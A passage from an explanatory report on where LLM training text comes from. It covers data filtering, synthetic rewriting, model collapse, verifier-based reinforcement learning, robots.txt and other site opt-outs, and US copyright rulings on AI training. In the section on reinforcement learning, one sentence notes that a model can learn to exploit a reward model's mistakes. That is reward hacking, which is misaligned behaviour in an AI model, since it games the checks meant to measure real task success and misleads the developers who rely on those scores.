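Patel and Han suspect that filtering matters less for large models because they have enough capacity to absorb poor pages along with good ones. Mohri and colleagues found evidence for this by training models of several sizes, for many passes, on 670 million tokens of raw Common Crawl text and on five filtered versions of it. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on filtered text, but models with 330 million or more did better on the raw text than on any filtered version after enough training.

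They then added junk, including documents with their words shuffled. A model with 330 million parameters trained on twice as much shuffled text as normal text at first did worse than the same model trained on the normal text alone, but later did better. The words "France" and "Paris" still tend to appear together in a shuffled page about France, and a large enough model can learn from that without losing what it has learned about ordinary word order.

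Raw text outperforms filtered text only when training uses a lot of compute. For a model with 1 billion parameters, raw text overtook text from a standard filter, RefinedWeb, after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. Extending the trend to the full 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues estimate that raw text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ operations. That is 2,000 times the compute of the largest known training run, and 20 times the compute at which Epoch AI forecasts developers will use up the stock of public text. Filtering is therefore still the better choice for models trained in 2026.

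How strictly to filter depends on how often the remaining text must be repeated. *Introspective X Training* (2026) reports that training only on the best-rated tier of text made results worse beyond about 10²¹ operations, apparently because the model had overfitted its small supply of top pages. The experiments at Apple showed that a looser selection can beat the top 1% of a collection for the same reason. When Sedova and colleagues made the amount of repetition equal, however, the higher-rated text always gave the lower loss. Lower-rated pages are therefore worth using only when the model would otherwise read the better ones too many times.

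*Repetition over Diversity* (2026) seems to contradict this. A model trained repeatedly on a small, strictly filtered set of German pages did better than one trained on fresh, randomly chosen German pages, even well beyond four epochs. But random pages are a weaker baseline than the next-best pages, which a slightly looser filter would admit. The paper also predicts that larger models will eventually need more unique text.

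Developers with more compute can therefore use a larger share of the web. In its forecast, Epoch AI in effect counts about a fifth of the indexed web as worth training on. If developers could use all of it, the stock would be five times as large, and the shortage would come a little less than two years later if datasets kept growing at their historical rate.

### Rewriting web pages

Rephrasing produces new training text from existing pages. A developer instructs a language model, called the generator, to turn a web page into another form, such as a tutorial, a set of questions and answers, or a table, then mixes the results with ordinary web text. *FineInstructions* (2026) describes the recipe behind the Nemotron-CC dataset, in which a model rewords selected pages, condenses them, lists the facts they contain and writes questions about them. According to Niklaus and colleagues, that project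 produced two trillion tokens of rewritten text. Rewriting adds little information, but it can spell out steps and relationships that the original page leaves implicit.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models at Meta, with up to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. With larger datasets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text alone. However, their web text was unfiltered, so a good part of the speed-up may have come from cleaning up pages that a classifier would have removed.

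Niklaus and colleagues made a harder comparison, between rewritten text and carefully filtered pages. The table gives average test scores for one style of rewriting, in which a generator with 1 billion parameters turned web pages into tutorials. Half the tokens in the training mixtures came from original pages.

| Training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| Low-rated web pages | 8.8 |
| High-rated web pages | 11.8 |
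| Tutorials from high-rated pages, with no original pages | 12.3 |
| High-rated pages mixed with tutorials from low-rated pages | 13.0 |
| DCLM, the best filtered web corpus | 13.8 |
| High-rated pages mixed with tutorials from high-rated pages | 14.3 |

The fourth row matters most for the supply of text. Replacing half of the high-rated pages with rewritten versions of poor ones improved the model, so rewriting can recover pages that a filter would discard. Other rewriting styles did better, and the best version of the resulting dataset, FinePhrase, scored 17.2.

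Some of this gain may reflect practice for the tests rather than better general training. Several tests consist of questions about a passage, and much of the rewritten text has the same format. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, training on text rewritten as tables gave a score of 7.7, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. Generators can also produce repetitive text. Qwen 3 began 7,619 of 10,000 mathematical rewrites with the same word. Text from a less consistent generator produced better models, even though many of its solutions were incomplete.

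Kang and colleagues found that the best share of rewritten text in training data is about 30%, while Niklaus and colleagues found it is 60% to 80%. Much of the gap is probably due to how they measured performance. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts human writing, which favours training on human writing. Niklaus and colleagues used tests that favour training on questions and answers. Kang and colleagues also found that a high share of rewritten text hurt larger models more, so the lower figure may be the safer guide for a large training run.

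*It's All Training* (2026) argues for leaving out web text altogether. A model with 600 million parameters, trained only on a machine-written corpus called SYNTH, beat otherwise identical models trained on Wikipedia or on educational PDF files by 11 to 17 points. Both of those comparison corpora are narrow, though, and the Wikipedia model was trained on the same text about 17 times. In the tests by Niklaus and colleagues, SYNTH scored 10.0, below the high-rated web pages.

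Large developers do not agree on the need for machine-written text. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 20-trillion-token mix that includes more than 8 trillion machine-written tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten from selected web pages. Microsoft, by contrast, used none in pretraining MAI-Thinking-1.

Compute is no longer much of an obstacle to generating training text. Niklaus and colleagues generated the 486 billion tokens of FinePhrase in about 14,700 GPU hours. They could use a small generator because models with more than about 1 billion parameters brought little benefit. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens would take around 300,000 GPU hours, or 5% of the GPU hours used to train Apertus.

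### Model collapse

If models learn from the output of earlier models, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 *Nature* paper. Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in one of every million documents and a model reproduces that frequency perfectly, a sample of a million documents from the model will still miss the fact 37% of the time by chance. When that happens, the next model trained on the sample cannot learn the fact or reproduce it. Real models also tend to overuse common phrasings, which speeds up the loss.

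This scenario assumes that each generation's output replaces the human text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) tests what happens when developers keep the old text and add the new. The researchers trained a model on a collection of short stories, used it to generate an equally large set, and repeated the cycle. Quality declined when the new stories replaced the old ones, but not when they were added to the existing collection. Adding stories also made the dataset larger each time, so later models trained for more steps, which may explain part of the advantage. The language models were tiny, with at most 125 million parameters, but the same pattern appeared in other kinds of generative model.

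Kang and colleagues cite theorists, Dohmatob and colleagues, who found that machine-written text did harm even when it made up only 1% of the training data. In Kang and colleagues' own experiments, the effect depended on how the text was produced. Rewritten web pages did no harm at any scale they tested. Textbooks that a model generated from keywords or outlines, rather than from whole pages, led to clearly higher loss when used alone. A mixture with two-thirds web text avoided most of this harm and did better than pure web text after about 20 billion tokens. All these results concern a single round of training on machine-written text, so they do not rule out slow damage over many generations.

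The remedy for collapse is to keep human text in the training data, and rewriting also needs human text to work from. Qin and colleagues, for example, made up to 16 paraphrases of a document they already had. A developer that respects a site's refusal can neither train on its pages nor rewrite them. The generator also learned from human text and may reproduce some of it, so a developer that wants to use only permitted text has to find out what the generator was trained on. Rewriting lets a developer get more training text from permitted pages, especially poor ones that a filter would have removed, but it cannot supply facts that appear only on pages that owners have withheld.

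### Learning from checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task and receives a score instead of predicting what a person wrote. In the version that *ReSyn* (2026) describes, the model writes several answers to a question, and a program called a verifier gives each one a 1 if it is correct and a 0 if it is not. The verifier might compare a number with the known solution or run code against tests. Training then makes the successful answers more likely. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this method the dominant way of training reasoning models after pretraining.

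The usual method, called GRPO, compares each answer's score with the average for its group. If two of eight answers are correct, the average score is 0.25. The correct answers are 0.75 above it and become more likely, while the wrong ones are 0.25 below it and become less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

Good tasks are therefore those the model sometimes solves. *HybridResearcher* (2026), on training models to carry out research, compares a pool of 21,000 candidate tasks with a much smaller selection from it. Training on the selection led to a score of 27.2%, compared with 21.0% for the full pool. In the selection, 71% of the groups had answers that differed enough to be useful, compared with 38% in the full pool. This training uses thousands of tasks, whereas pretraining uses trillions of tokens. The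 model writes most of the text it learns from, and ReSyn also generates the tasks and verifiers automatically.

Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check whether an answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, notes that a fixed check needs few resources, gives consistent results and is hard to cheat, but that most open-ended requests have no such check. For those, developers train a second model to imitate human judgments, and the first model can learn to exploit the second's mistakes. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift, in medicine for example, towards models that grade answers against a written list of criteria, which somebody still has to choose.

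### Does reinforcement learning still need pretraining?

If a model never succeeds at a task, the reinforcement learning method GRPO has nothing to reward. *Wan-R1* (2026) shows this with a video model solving mazes. The base model almost never solved one, and reinforcement learning gave poor results until the model had first trained on examples of correct solutions.

Language models get most of that initial competence from pretraining. *Structure Over Scale* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to three models with about 8 billion parameters each, which had already trained on 15 to 36 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning also seems to partly bring out abilities a model already has. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites a 2025 finding that the mathematical model Qwen2.5-Math improved even when its rewards were random. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct,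 so the improvement must have drawn on what the model had learned earlier.

Training on worked examples can sometimes produce most of the improvement, leaving little for reinforcement learning to add. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) raised a model's accuracy on the harder problems from 31% to 79% by training it on 1,200 correct solutions. Reinforcement learning after that added 0.22 percentage points, which could be chance, and 0.33 points on less familiar problems. The study cost $8.69 in compute, so it is weak evidence about the long runs at large companies. The trained model also tended to make the same mistake in every attempt, which illustrates the weakness of learning by comparing answers within a group.

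Reinforcement learning may even increase the demand for pretraining text. The model has to generate an enormous number of answers during training, which, like heavy use by customers, favours a smaller model trained on more text. Patel and Han give this as one reason leading developers heavily overtrain their models.

Spending on tasks and human expertise is hard to establish. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese laboratories pay US data-labelling firms about $500 million a year. The reports do not separate ordinary labelling from environments for reinforcement learning (a task, the software in which the model attempts it, and a check of the result). The total also excludes spending by American laboratories and Chinese laboratories' spending at home. Still, this money pays for new human work rather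 than licences, which suggests a shortage of particular kinds of data, such as expert solutions and well-designed tasks, that the web would not supply in sufficient quantity even if all of it were licensed.

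## How much web text do site owners' restrictions remove?

Published figures for the share of the web that site owners withhold from AI developers range from under 1% to over half. Most of that spread comes from differences in what researchers counted, and the rest from the different ways a site can refuse.

### How a crawler reads robots.txt

Site owners usually refuse crawlers through robots.txt, a file format that dates from the 1990s. Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* how a crawler should read the file under the current internet standard. The file contains groups of rules, each under the name of a crawler or under an asterisk. The asterisk group applies only to crawlers that have no group of their own. Within its group, a crawler follows the longest rule that matches the page's address.

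Suppose a site's robots.txt file has one group of rules that closes every page to GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI, and an asterisk group that closes only the login pages to all other crawlers. GPTBot should fetch nothing, while Anthropic's ClaudeBot may fetch everything except the login pages. If a site has no robots.txt file, crawlers may fetch everything.

A site owner who wants to refuse only AI crawlers has to know all their names. Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) found in *Consent in Crisis* that 4.5% of sites refused names that Anthropic does not recognise but did not refuse its crawler, ClaudeBot. Companies also use different names for different purposes. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search, and ChatGPT-User for pages that a user asks it to open. Refusing Google-Extended, which is a label rather than a separate crawler, limits how Google's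 AI models may use the site, but Googlebot still fetches the pages for search.

Obeying robots.txt is voluntary. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, cite tests in which crawlers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected it. Mehri and colleagues cite an experiment in which compliance varied by type of crawler and fell as the rules became stricter. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a more expressive format, points out that robots.txt gives a site no way to check that a visitor calling itself GPTBot is GPTBot.

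Site owners often do not write the file themselves. Lawenda (2026) checked 3.4 million Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German sites for opt-outs in October 2026 for *Who sets the consent signal?*. Shoptet, a platform for online shops, had begun adding a line against AI training to its customers' files by default, apparently in August or September. That default accounts for 78% of the opt-outs on the Czech list, and without it the share of Czech sites opting out would fall from 3.82% to 0.84%. Where owners have to switch on a platform's opt-out themselves, at most 2.1% do. A single company can therefore sharply raise the number of opt-outs within weeks by changing a default.

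### Terms, paywalls and network blocks

Site owners have several other ways to refuse, and only some of them physically stop a crawler.

| Method | Who sets it | Does it stop a crawler technically? | Do crawlers comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Site owner or hosting platform | No | The best-known AI companies' crawlers generally do; others vary |
| Terms of service | Site owner | No | Mostly not |
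| Paywall | Site owner | Yes, for the text behind it | They need paid access or a way round it |
| Network block | Site owner, or the network provider by default | Yes, if the provider recognises the crawler | Disguised crawlers may get through |
| Machine-readable statement about AI use | Site owner or platform | No | Several large companies have promised to |
| Pay-per-crawl | Site owner, through a network provider | Yes, on the same condition as a network block | They pay or go without |

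Terms of service can set conditions that robots.txt cannot, such as a ban on using the text to build a competing product. But they are written for people, and Longpre and colleagues note that most crawlers do not follow them. The effect of these terms depends on whether an owner can enforce them in court.

Network blocks are harder for crawlers to ignore. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for more than 20% of web domains, can turn a crawler away before its request reaches the site. In 2025, Cloudflare reported that GPTBot reached 29% of Cloudflare customers' sites, down from 35% a year earlier, as more sites blocked it. The share reached by Bytespider, a crawler from TikTok's owner ByteDance, fell from over 40% to 9%.

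Blocking is difficult when one crawler collects pages for both search and training. A site that blocks Googlebot, for example, risks disappearing from Google's search results. According to *Cloudflare's Web Crawler Flare-Up*, a 2026 news report, such mixed crawling makes up 36.6% of the total, and crawling for training alone makes up 51.8%. In July 2026, Lee and Becker announced in *Your site, your rules* that Cloudflare would soon also block Googlebot and Microsoft's Bingbot for customers who blocked training. Cloudflare dropped the plan in September. Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that the customer's choice now produces a robots.txt rule instead. Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs, according to Southern (2026) in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, and Bing plans to do so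 in early 2027. These companies will still have copies of the pages, so the owner has to trust them not to use the copies for training.

Newer signals also cover how content is used instead of whether crawlers can access it. Content Signals, which Cloudflare introduced in 2025, lets a site allow search but refuse training with a line in robots.txt. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, recommends thirteen ways of opting out, which suggests how fragmented the field is. CNA's *AI giants promise publishers new way to block some scraping* (2026) describes a plan to replace the separate commands for each crawler with one standard instruction. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will honour it, according to TechRadar's *Google and Microsoft among those signing up to OpenAI's plan*.

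None of these signals includes a price. In 2025, Cloudflare opened a pay-per-crawl marketplace where sites can charge crawlers for access. It also plans to pay publishers when their content shapes an AI answer, according to *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up* (Constantin, 2026). Payments for answers are a poor guide to what pretraining text would cost, because an answer may draw on one article while pretraining draws on billions of pages.

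### The first large audit

Longpre and colleagues examined the sites behind C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three public collections of training text made from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 sites that supplied the most tokens to each collection (3,950 sites in all) and a random sample of 10,000 from the 10.1 million sites that appear in all three. For each site, they looked up monthly archived copies of robots.txt and the terms of service from January 2016 to April 2024. They counted a site's tokens as restricted if its robots.txt barred at least one of seven organisations from the whole site: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

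In mid-2023, robots.txt restricted about 1% of the tokens in these collections. In August, OpenAI announced that GPTBot would obey the file, and by April 2024 the restricted share had risen to 5–7%. Among the top sources, the share rose from under 3% to 20–33% in a year.

Terms of service restricted far more.

| Collection | Tokens restricted by robots.txt | Tokens restricted by terms of service |
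|---|---|---|
| C4 | 5.0% (±1.5) | 43.2% (±15.2) |
| RefinedWeb | 6.6% (±2.3) | 52.8% (±30.3) |
| Dolma | 5.6% (±1.9) | 52.3% (±15.4) |

The figures for terms are much less certain, as their margins of error show. They also include general bans on crawling, and terms that specifically mention generative AI became common only in 2024. Lawenda searched only for clauses that forbid text mining or AI training, and estimated that fewer than 0.1% of sites in each of the five European countries had one. The two results are compatible because a few large sites with lawyers can account for a great deal of text.

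If the same shares applied to the whole indexed web and training datasets grew 2.4-fold a year, obeying robots.txt would bring forward the date when training exhausts the stock of text by about a month. Obeying sites' terms as well would remove about half the text and bring the date forward by at least eight to ten months. Even this larger loss is small compared with the growth in demand.

### Later counts

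Longpre and colleagues forecast that robots.txt would restrict another 2% to 4% of tokens by April 2025. The Apertus filter, which used robots.txt files from January 2025, removed about 8% of English tokens, in line with that forecast. Most later audits count sites rather than tokens.

| Source | Date | What it counted | Share refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Million most visited sites, GPTBot only | 10.6% |
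| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | September 2025 | Thousand most visited sites, GPTBot only | 25.2% |
| Rijo | September 2026 | Cloudflare's customers, any AI training | 17% |
| Mehri and colleagues | October 2026 | 569 startups' sites, any AI training crawler | 3.2% |
| Lawenda | October 2026 | 3.4 million sites in five European countries | 0.7% to 3.8% |

The startups sampled by Mehri and colleagues probably have a low refusal rate because they want AI systems to find them. The researchers' own company sells measurements of how visible firms are in AI answers. News publishers refuse much more often. HasData, which sells web-scraping services, reports in its *AI crawler block index* that 50.5% of them refuse GPTBot, compared with 7.9% of 10,000 popular sites. Lawenda cites a Reuters Institute count showing that 48% of the top news sites in ten countries refused OpenAI's crawlers at the end of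 2023. The samples differ, but the similar figures suggest that most of the large publishers inclined to refuse did so within months of getting the option.

These counts don't give an up-to-date share of tokens. Restrictions were still spreading in 2025, so a reasonable guess is that they remove about a tenth of English web text as of late 2026, though this could be well off.

### Why the counts disagree

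Popular sites restrict crawling much more often than obscure ones, so the result of a study depends heavily on whether it counts sites or tokens. In the audit by Longpre and colleagues, 26.5% of the top 2,000 sites had a restrictive robots.txt, compared with 3.4% of random sites. Most text comes from the millions of smaller sites, so the restricted share of a whole collection is much closer to the low figure. C4's overall 5% is roughly what would result if the top sources supplied about 7% of the tokens and restricted 28% of them, while the rest of the web restricted 3.4%.

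The amount of text removed also depends on the crawler. Restrictions covered 25.9% of the tokens from C4's top sources for OpenAI's crawlers, 13.3% for Common Crawl's and 4.1% for Meta's. A figure that counts text restricted for at least one AI crawler therefore overstates the loss to any single developer.

Audits that start from Common Crawl miss most of the sites that refuse its crawler. Lawenda measured the effect with a random sample from the official register of Slovak domains. Of the reachable sites, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% of those also on the Common Crawl list. About a third of the opt-outs were not on the list. Counting network blocks, which don't appear in robots.txt, would raise the share of refusals further.

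Studies also differ on whether a refusal applies to pages copied before it. Common Crawl follows the rules in force when it visits, so a page it copied in 2018 stays in the archive even if the owner refused in 2023. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, applied later refusals to old copies, as the Apertus team did. In Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's sample of FineWeb-Edu, a selection of educational pages from Common Crawl, more than 20% of the tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that were closed to Common Crawl's crawler by August 2025. A developer that applies refusals retroactively would lose this text. The share is well above the 8% that Fan and colleagues removed from FineWeb-Edu, probably in part because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled only from the million most visited sites.

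### The text that owners withhold

News sites refuse crawlers most often. By April 2024, robots.txt restricted nearly 45% of the news tokens from the top sources, up from 3% a year earlier. When Fan and colleagues applied opt-outs, the 20 sites that lost the most documents were mainly in news, science and technology, and health. Online shops refuse less often. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 4% of popular shops blocked GPTBot. Shoptet's new default could raise that share in the countries where it operates, but it would mostly remove product pages.

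Reliable news sites refuse AI crawlers more often than unreliable ones. Using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that assesses news outlets, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting refused GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found the same pattern. According to Lawenda's summary, 60.0% of its reputable news sites with a robots.txt file refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of its misinformation sites, and popularity alone did not explain the gap.

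It is less clear that training data has become worse as a result. Between the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, the share of tokens from outlets rated high for factual reporting fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti do not claim that refusals caused the shift in sources, and these outlets were already a tiny part of the collection. They also scored FineWeb's pages with the classifier used to select educational text, and the share of tokens that passed rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. That classifier does not check pages for accuracy, so it could miss a decline in factual quality.

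Fan and colleagues found little change in the overall mix of topics and formats after they removed opted-out pages. The shares of news articles and of science and technology content fell somewhat, and the share of personal blogs rose. A developer that obeys robots.txt therefore loses certain specialist sources but keeps a similar mix of web text overall. The loss would barely affect general measures of quality, but it could matter for a model meant to answer medical questions.

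### Copies on other sites

A robots.txt file covers only the site that hosts it. When another site republishes an article, that site's rules apply to the copy, even if the original publisher has disallowed every crawler.

To see how much withheld text remains this way, Fan and colleagues searched FineWeb-Edu before and after removing the sites that had opted out. They looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with pages from three of those sites.

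| Original site | Matching documents before filtering | Matching documents after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| *The New York Times* | 0.354% | 0.267% |
| Medical Xpress | 0.702% | 0.637% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.539% | 0.348% |

Matches with *The New York Times* were still about three quarters as common after filtering as before. Many of the examples the team read were republished articles. By contrast, the surviving Medical Xpress passages came from other sources that the site itself had republished. The Stack Exchange matches were mostly references to other websites. A match therefore does not prove that a whole article survived or that the site that opted out wrote the passage.

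Because sites republish each other's text, refusals remove less information than their share of tokens suggests. A widely reported event will appear on many sites that have not opted out, sometimes in the same words. But an unusual medical explanation or an answer to an obscure programming question may exist on only one site. Copies are a problem for developers that want to respect the original owner's wishes, because checking each site's robots.txt will not identify them.

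### Old crawls and new developers

An opt-out that applies only at crawl time limits future collection more than past collection. The Olmo 3 team, for example, could use Common Crawl editions going back to 2013, long before sites began to refuse AI crawlers. A new developer can download those editions too, but not the private crawls that older companies have accumulated. It also can't replace those private crawls by crawling sites that have since opted out, unless it ignores the sites' current rules or gets permission.

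Site owners tend to favour companies that can pay. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Wall Street Journal*, *The Washington Post*, *Le Monde* and several other newspapers allowed OpenAI's crawlers while refusing others, which they attribute to licensing agreements. Owners trying to keep their text from large AI companies have often blocked Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive, which leaves the universities and startups that rely on it in a weaker position. In the 2024 audit, when top sources restricted at least one of the organisations studied, they restricted Common Crawl in 83.4% of cases and Meta in 52.2%.

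New text is harder to replace than old text, even for a company with a large archive. A year's new pages are only a small part of all web text, but a newspaper's pages from 2022 don't cover the events of 2026, and an old crawl of a medical site may give advice that doctors have since abandoned. A developer that obeys site owners' restrictions must get newer information from other sites or pay for it.

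## What does copyright law allow developers to train on?

A law-abiding developer has to respect a site owner's refusal only where the law backs it. Copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission, and training involves copying because software has to store a text before a model can learn from it. Countries make different exceptions to this rule. US judges decide case by case, the European Union lets owners opt out, Britain requires permission for most commercial training, and Japan seldom requires it.

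### Fair use

Fair use is the US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors, with no formula for combining them. The first is the purpose of the copying, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose or adds something new. The second is the nature of the work, since creative writing gets more protection than factual writing. The third is how much of the work the defendant copied, and the fourth is the effect on the work's market or value.

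Each side in the AI cases relies on a different precedent. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York let Google scan millions of library books without permission, because Google used the scans for a search engine that showed readers only short snippets. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait based on a photograph, which made commercial copying harder to defend when the copy serves a similar purpose to the original. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, argues in a court brief that the Warhol decision undermines many older rulings that AI companies cite.

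### Bought books and pirated books

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, which Judge William Alsup decided in California in June 2025, three authors sued Anthropic over the books it used to train its Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate libraries. It later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. It kept the files in a permanent library and trained on selections from it.

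Alsup judged each use separately. He found the training "exceedingly transformative" and therefore fair. The authors had not claimed that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also found the scanning fair, because each file replaced a paper copy that Anthropic had bought and destroyed, and the company did not distribute the files. He ruled that building a library of pirated copies was not fair use. Buying a copy of the same book later would not remove liability for the piracy, though it might reduce the damages.

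Alsup also rejected two arguments about market harm. The authors said they had lost licence fees for training, and he replied that copyright did not entitle them to that market. They also feared a flood of competing books, and he compared this complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well.

Under this ruling, a developer that is refused a licence can still buy a copy of the book, scan it and train on it, at the cost of the book and the scanning. But Alsup's reasoning relied on Anthropic keeping the scans to itself, so it does not support a company that scans a library and shares the files with others. Each developer would have to buy its own copies. The ruling also comes from a single trial judge, and the case settled before an appeals court could review it.

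Anthropic settled because the piracy claims were heading for trial. US law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 per work for wilful copying, and the pirate libraries held seven million files. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,100 for each of roughly 482,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. The settlement covered far fewer works than there were files because it excluded duplicates and books without an ISBN or a timely US copyright registration. It resolved claims over past copying and did not include a licence for future training.

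Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) dates the final approval to July 2026, but it wrongly says that an appeals court upheld the *Bartz* ruling, so the date is uncertain.

The settlement was very expensive for the amount of text involved. The 482,000 books contain about 67 billion tokens, assuming 140,000 tokens per book, the average in the sample that Villalobos and colleagues used. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on 30 trillion tokens, almost 450 times as many, which would have cost about $670 billion at the same price per token. Buying and scanning used copies of all 482,000 books would have cost far less than the settlement, about $5 million at an illustrative $10 per book.

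### The market dilution theory

Two days after the *Bartz* ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same federal district decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta for training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Meta won, although it had not paid for the books. Chhabria found the training highly transformative and treated the downloading as a step towards it, whereas Alsup had treated downloading as a separate use.

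Chhabria considered three kinds of market harm. The first was that a model might reproduce the books, but Meta's expert could not get Llama to output more than 50 words from any of them. The second was that authors might lose licence fees for training, but he found that argument circular, since nobody owes a fee for a use that is fair. He was much more worried about the third, market dilution. A model trained on books can produce large numbers of new ones, which could take sales from human authors even if they copy no sentences. He expected this to hurt little-known writers of romances or spy novels more than famous authors whose readers look for them by name.

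The judge thought that market dilution would often defeat a fair use defence, but the plaintiffs had barely raised it and had offered no useful evidence of lost sales. He wrote that the ruling "stands only for the proposition that these plaintiffs made the wrong arguments". Because the case was not a class action, the ruling applies only to the thirteen plaintiffs.

The market dilution theory has two weaknesses. Copyright normally protects authors against copying, not competition, so a new spy novel doesn't infringe merely by being a spy novel. A single plaintiff's book also contributes almost nothing to a model's ability to write others. On the second point, however, judges are supposed to consider what would happen to the market if everyone copied in the same way, and a model trained on no protected novels might write much worse novels. The US Copyright Office supported the theory in a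 May 2025 report but admitted that there was little precedent for it.

If judges accept the theory of market dilution, the text that developers may train on will depend on what their models can produce as well as on how they got the text. Training on fiction would be legally riskier than training on, say, old technical manuals, because readers can easily substitute one light novel for another.

### The first appellate ruling

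The first US appeals court decision on AI training came on 29 September 2026, in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. Ross, a startup that has since closed, built a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions. The opinions are free for anyone to use, and Ross had about ten million of them. Ross used about 25,000 memos to teach the software which passages answered a question well. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages graded from "great" to "irrelevant".

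Ross's contractors had based many of those questions on headnotes, short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. According to the law firm Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted Content Is Fair Use* (2026), Thomson Reuters argued that Ross had turned to a contractor after Thomson Reuters refused it a licence.

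The case concerned 2,243 headnotes. Westlaw's editors try to keep each one under 800 characters, so the disputed text was probably no more than about 450,000 tokens, or three average books. A small amount of well-chosen text can be valuable enough to a developer of specialised software to justify a six-year lawsuit.

In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were original enough for copyright, and Ross had used them for much the same purpose as Westlaw, to compete with it. Ross had advertised its product as an alternative to Westlaw, and some law firms had switched. Ross pointed out that its users never saw the headnotes. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial work* (2026) reports that the court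 regarded training as an intermediate step towards a rival product and called the use "minimally transformative at best".

In stating its holding, the appeals court relies on direct competition and similar purpose. Mills describes the ruling more broadly, as a rule that training is not fair use wherever a market for licensing the text exists or is emerging, but the court's statement contains no such rule. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, which had ruled for Thomson Reuters in February 2025, did count harm to the company's ability to sell its data for training as well as harm to its research business, according to Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025). Mills also quotes the appeals court as saying that the market for headnotes as training text is "rapidly developing". This goes further than Alsup and Chhabria, who gave lost training fees no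 weight, but licensing was one consideration in a case where customers could replace the original product with the defendant's.

The two main camps of commentators disagree about how much the ruling matters. The Authors Alliance, a nonprofit that represents authors who want their work to circulate widely, objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misunderstood merger and did a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. The objection has some force because Thomson Reuters tells its editors to follow the judge's language in most cases, but the court found enough creativity in the editors' choice of which point to summarise and which facts to include.

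Madigan (2026), of the Copyright Alliance, draws the opposite lesson in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. His side can point out that language models also use protected text as an intermediate step towards a commercial product. Yet Ross's software could only retrieve existing passages, and Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court made a point of saying this was not a generative AI case. Even the trial court distinguished Ross from Google Books mainly by the similarity between Ross's service and Westlaw's, as Sag (2025) complained in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*.

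The ruling therefore poses the greatest risk to developers whose product replaces its source, such as a medical assistant trained on a subscription medical encyclopedia. It is less relevant to a general model that learns from millions of sites, although such a model can also answer legal and medical questions. The decision binds federal courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Many technology companies are incorporated in Delaware, so rights holders can often sue them there.

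### The New York case against OpenAI

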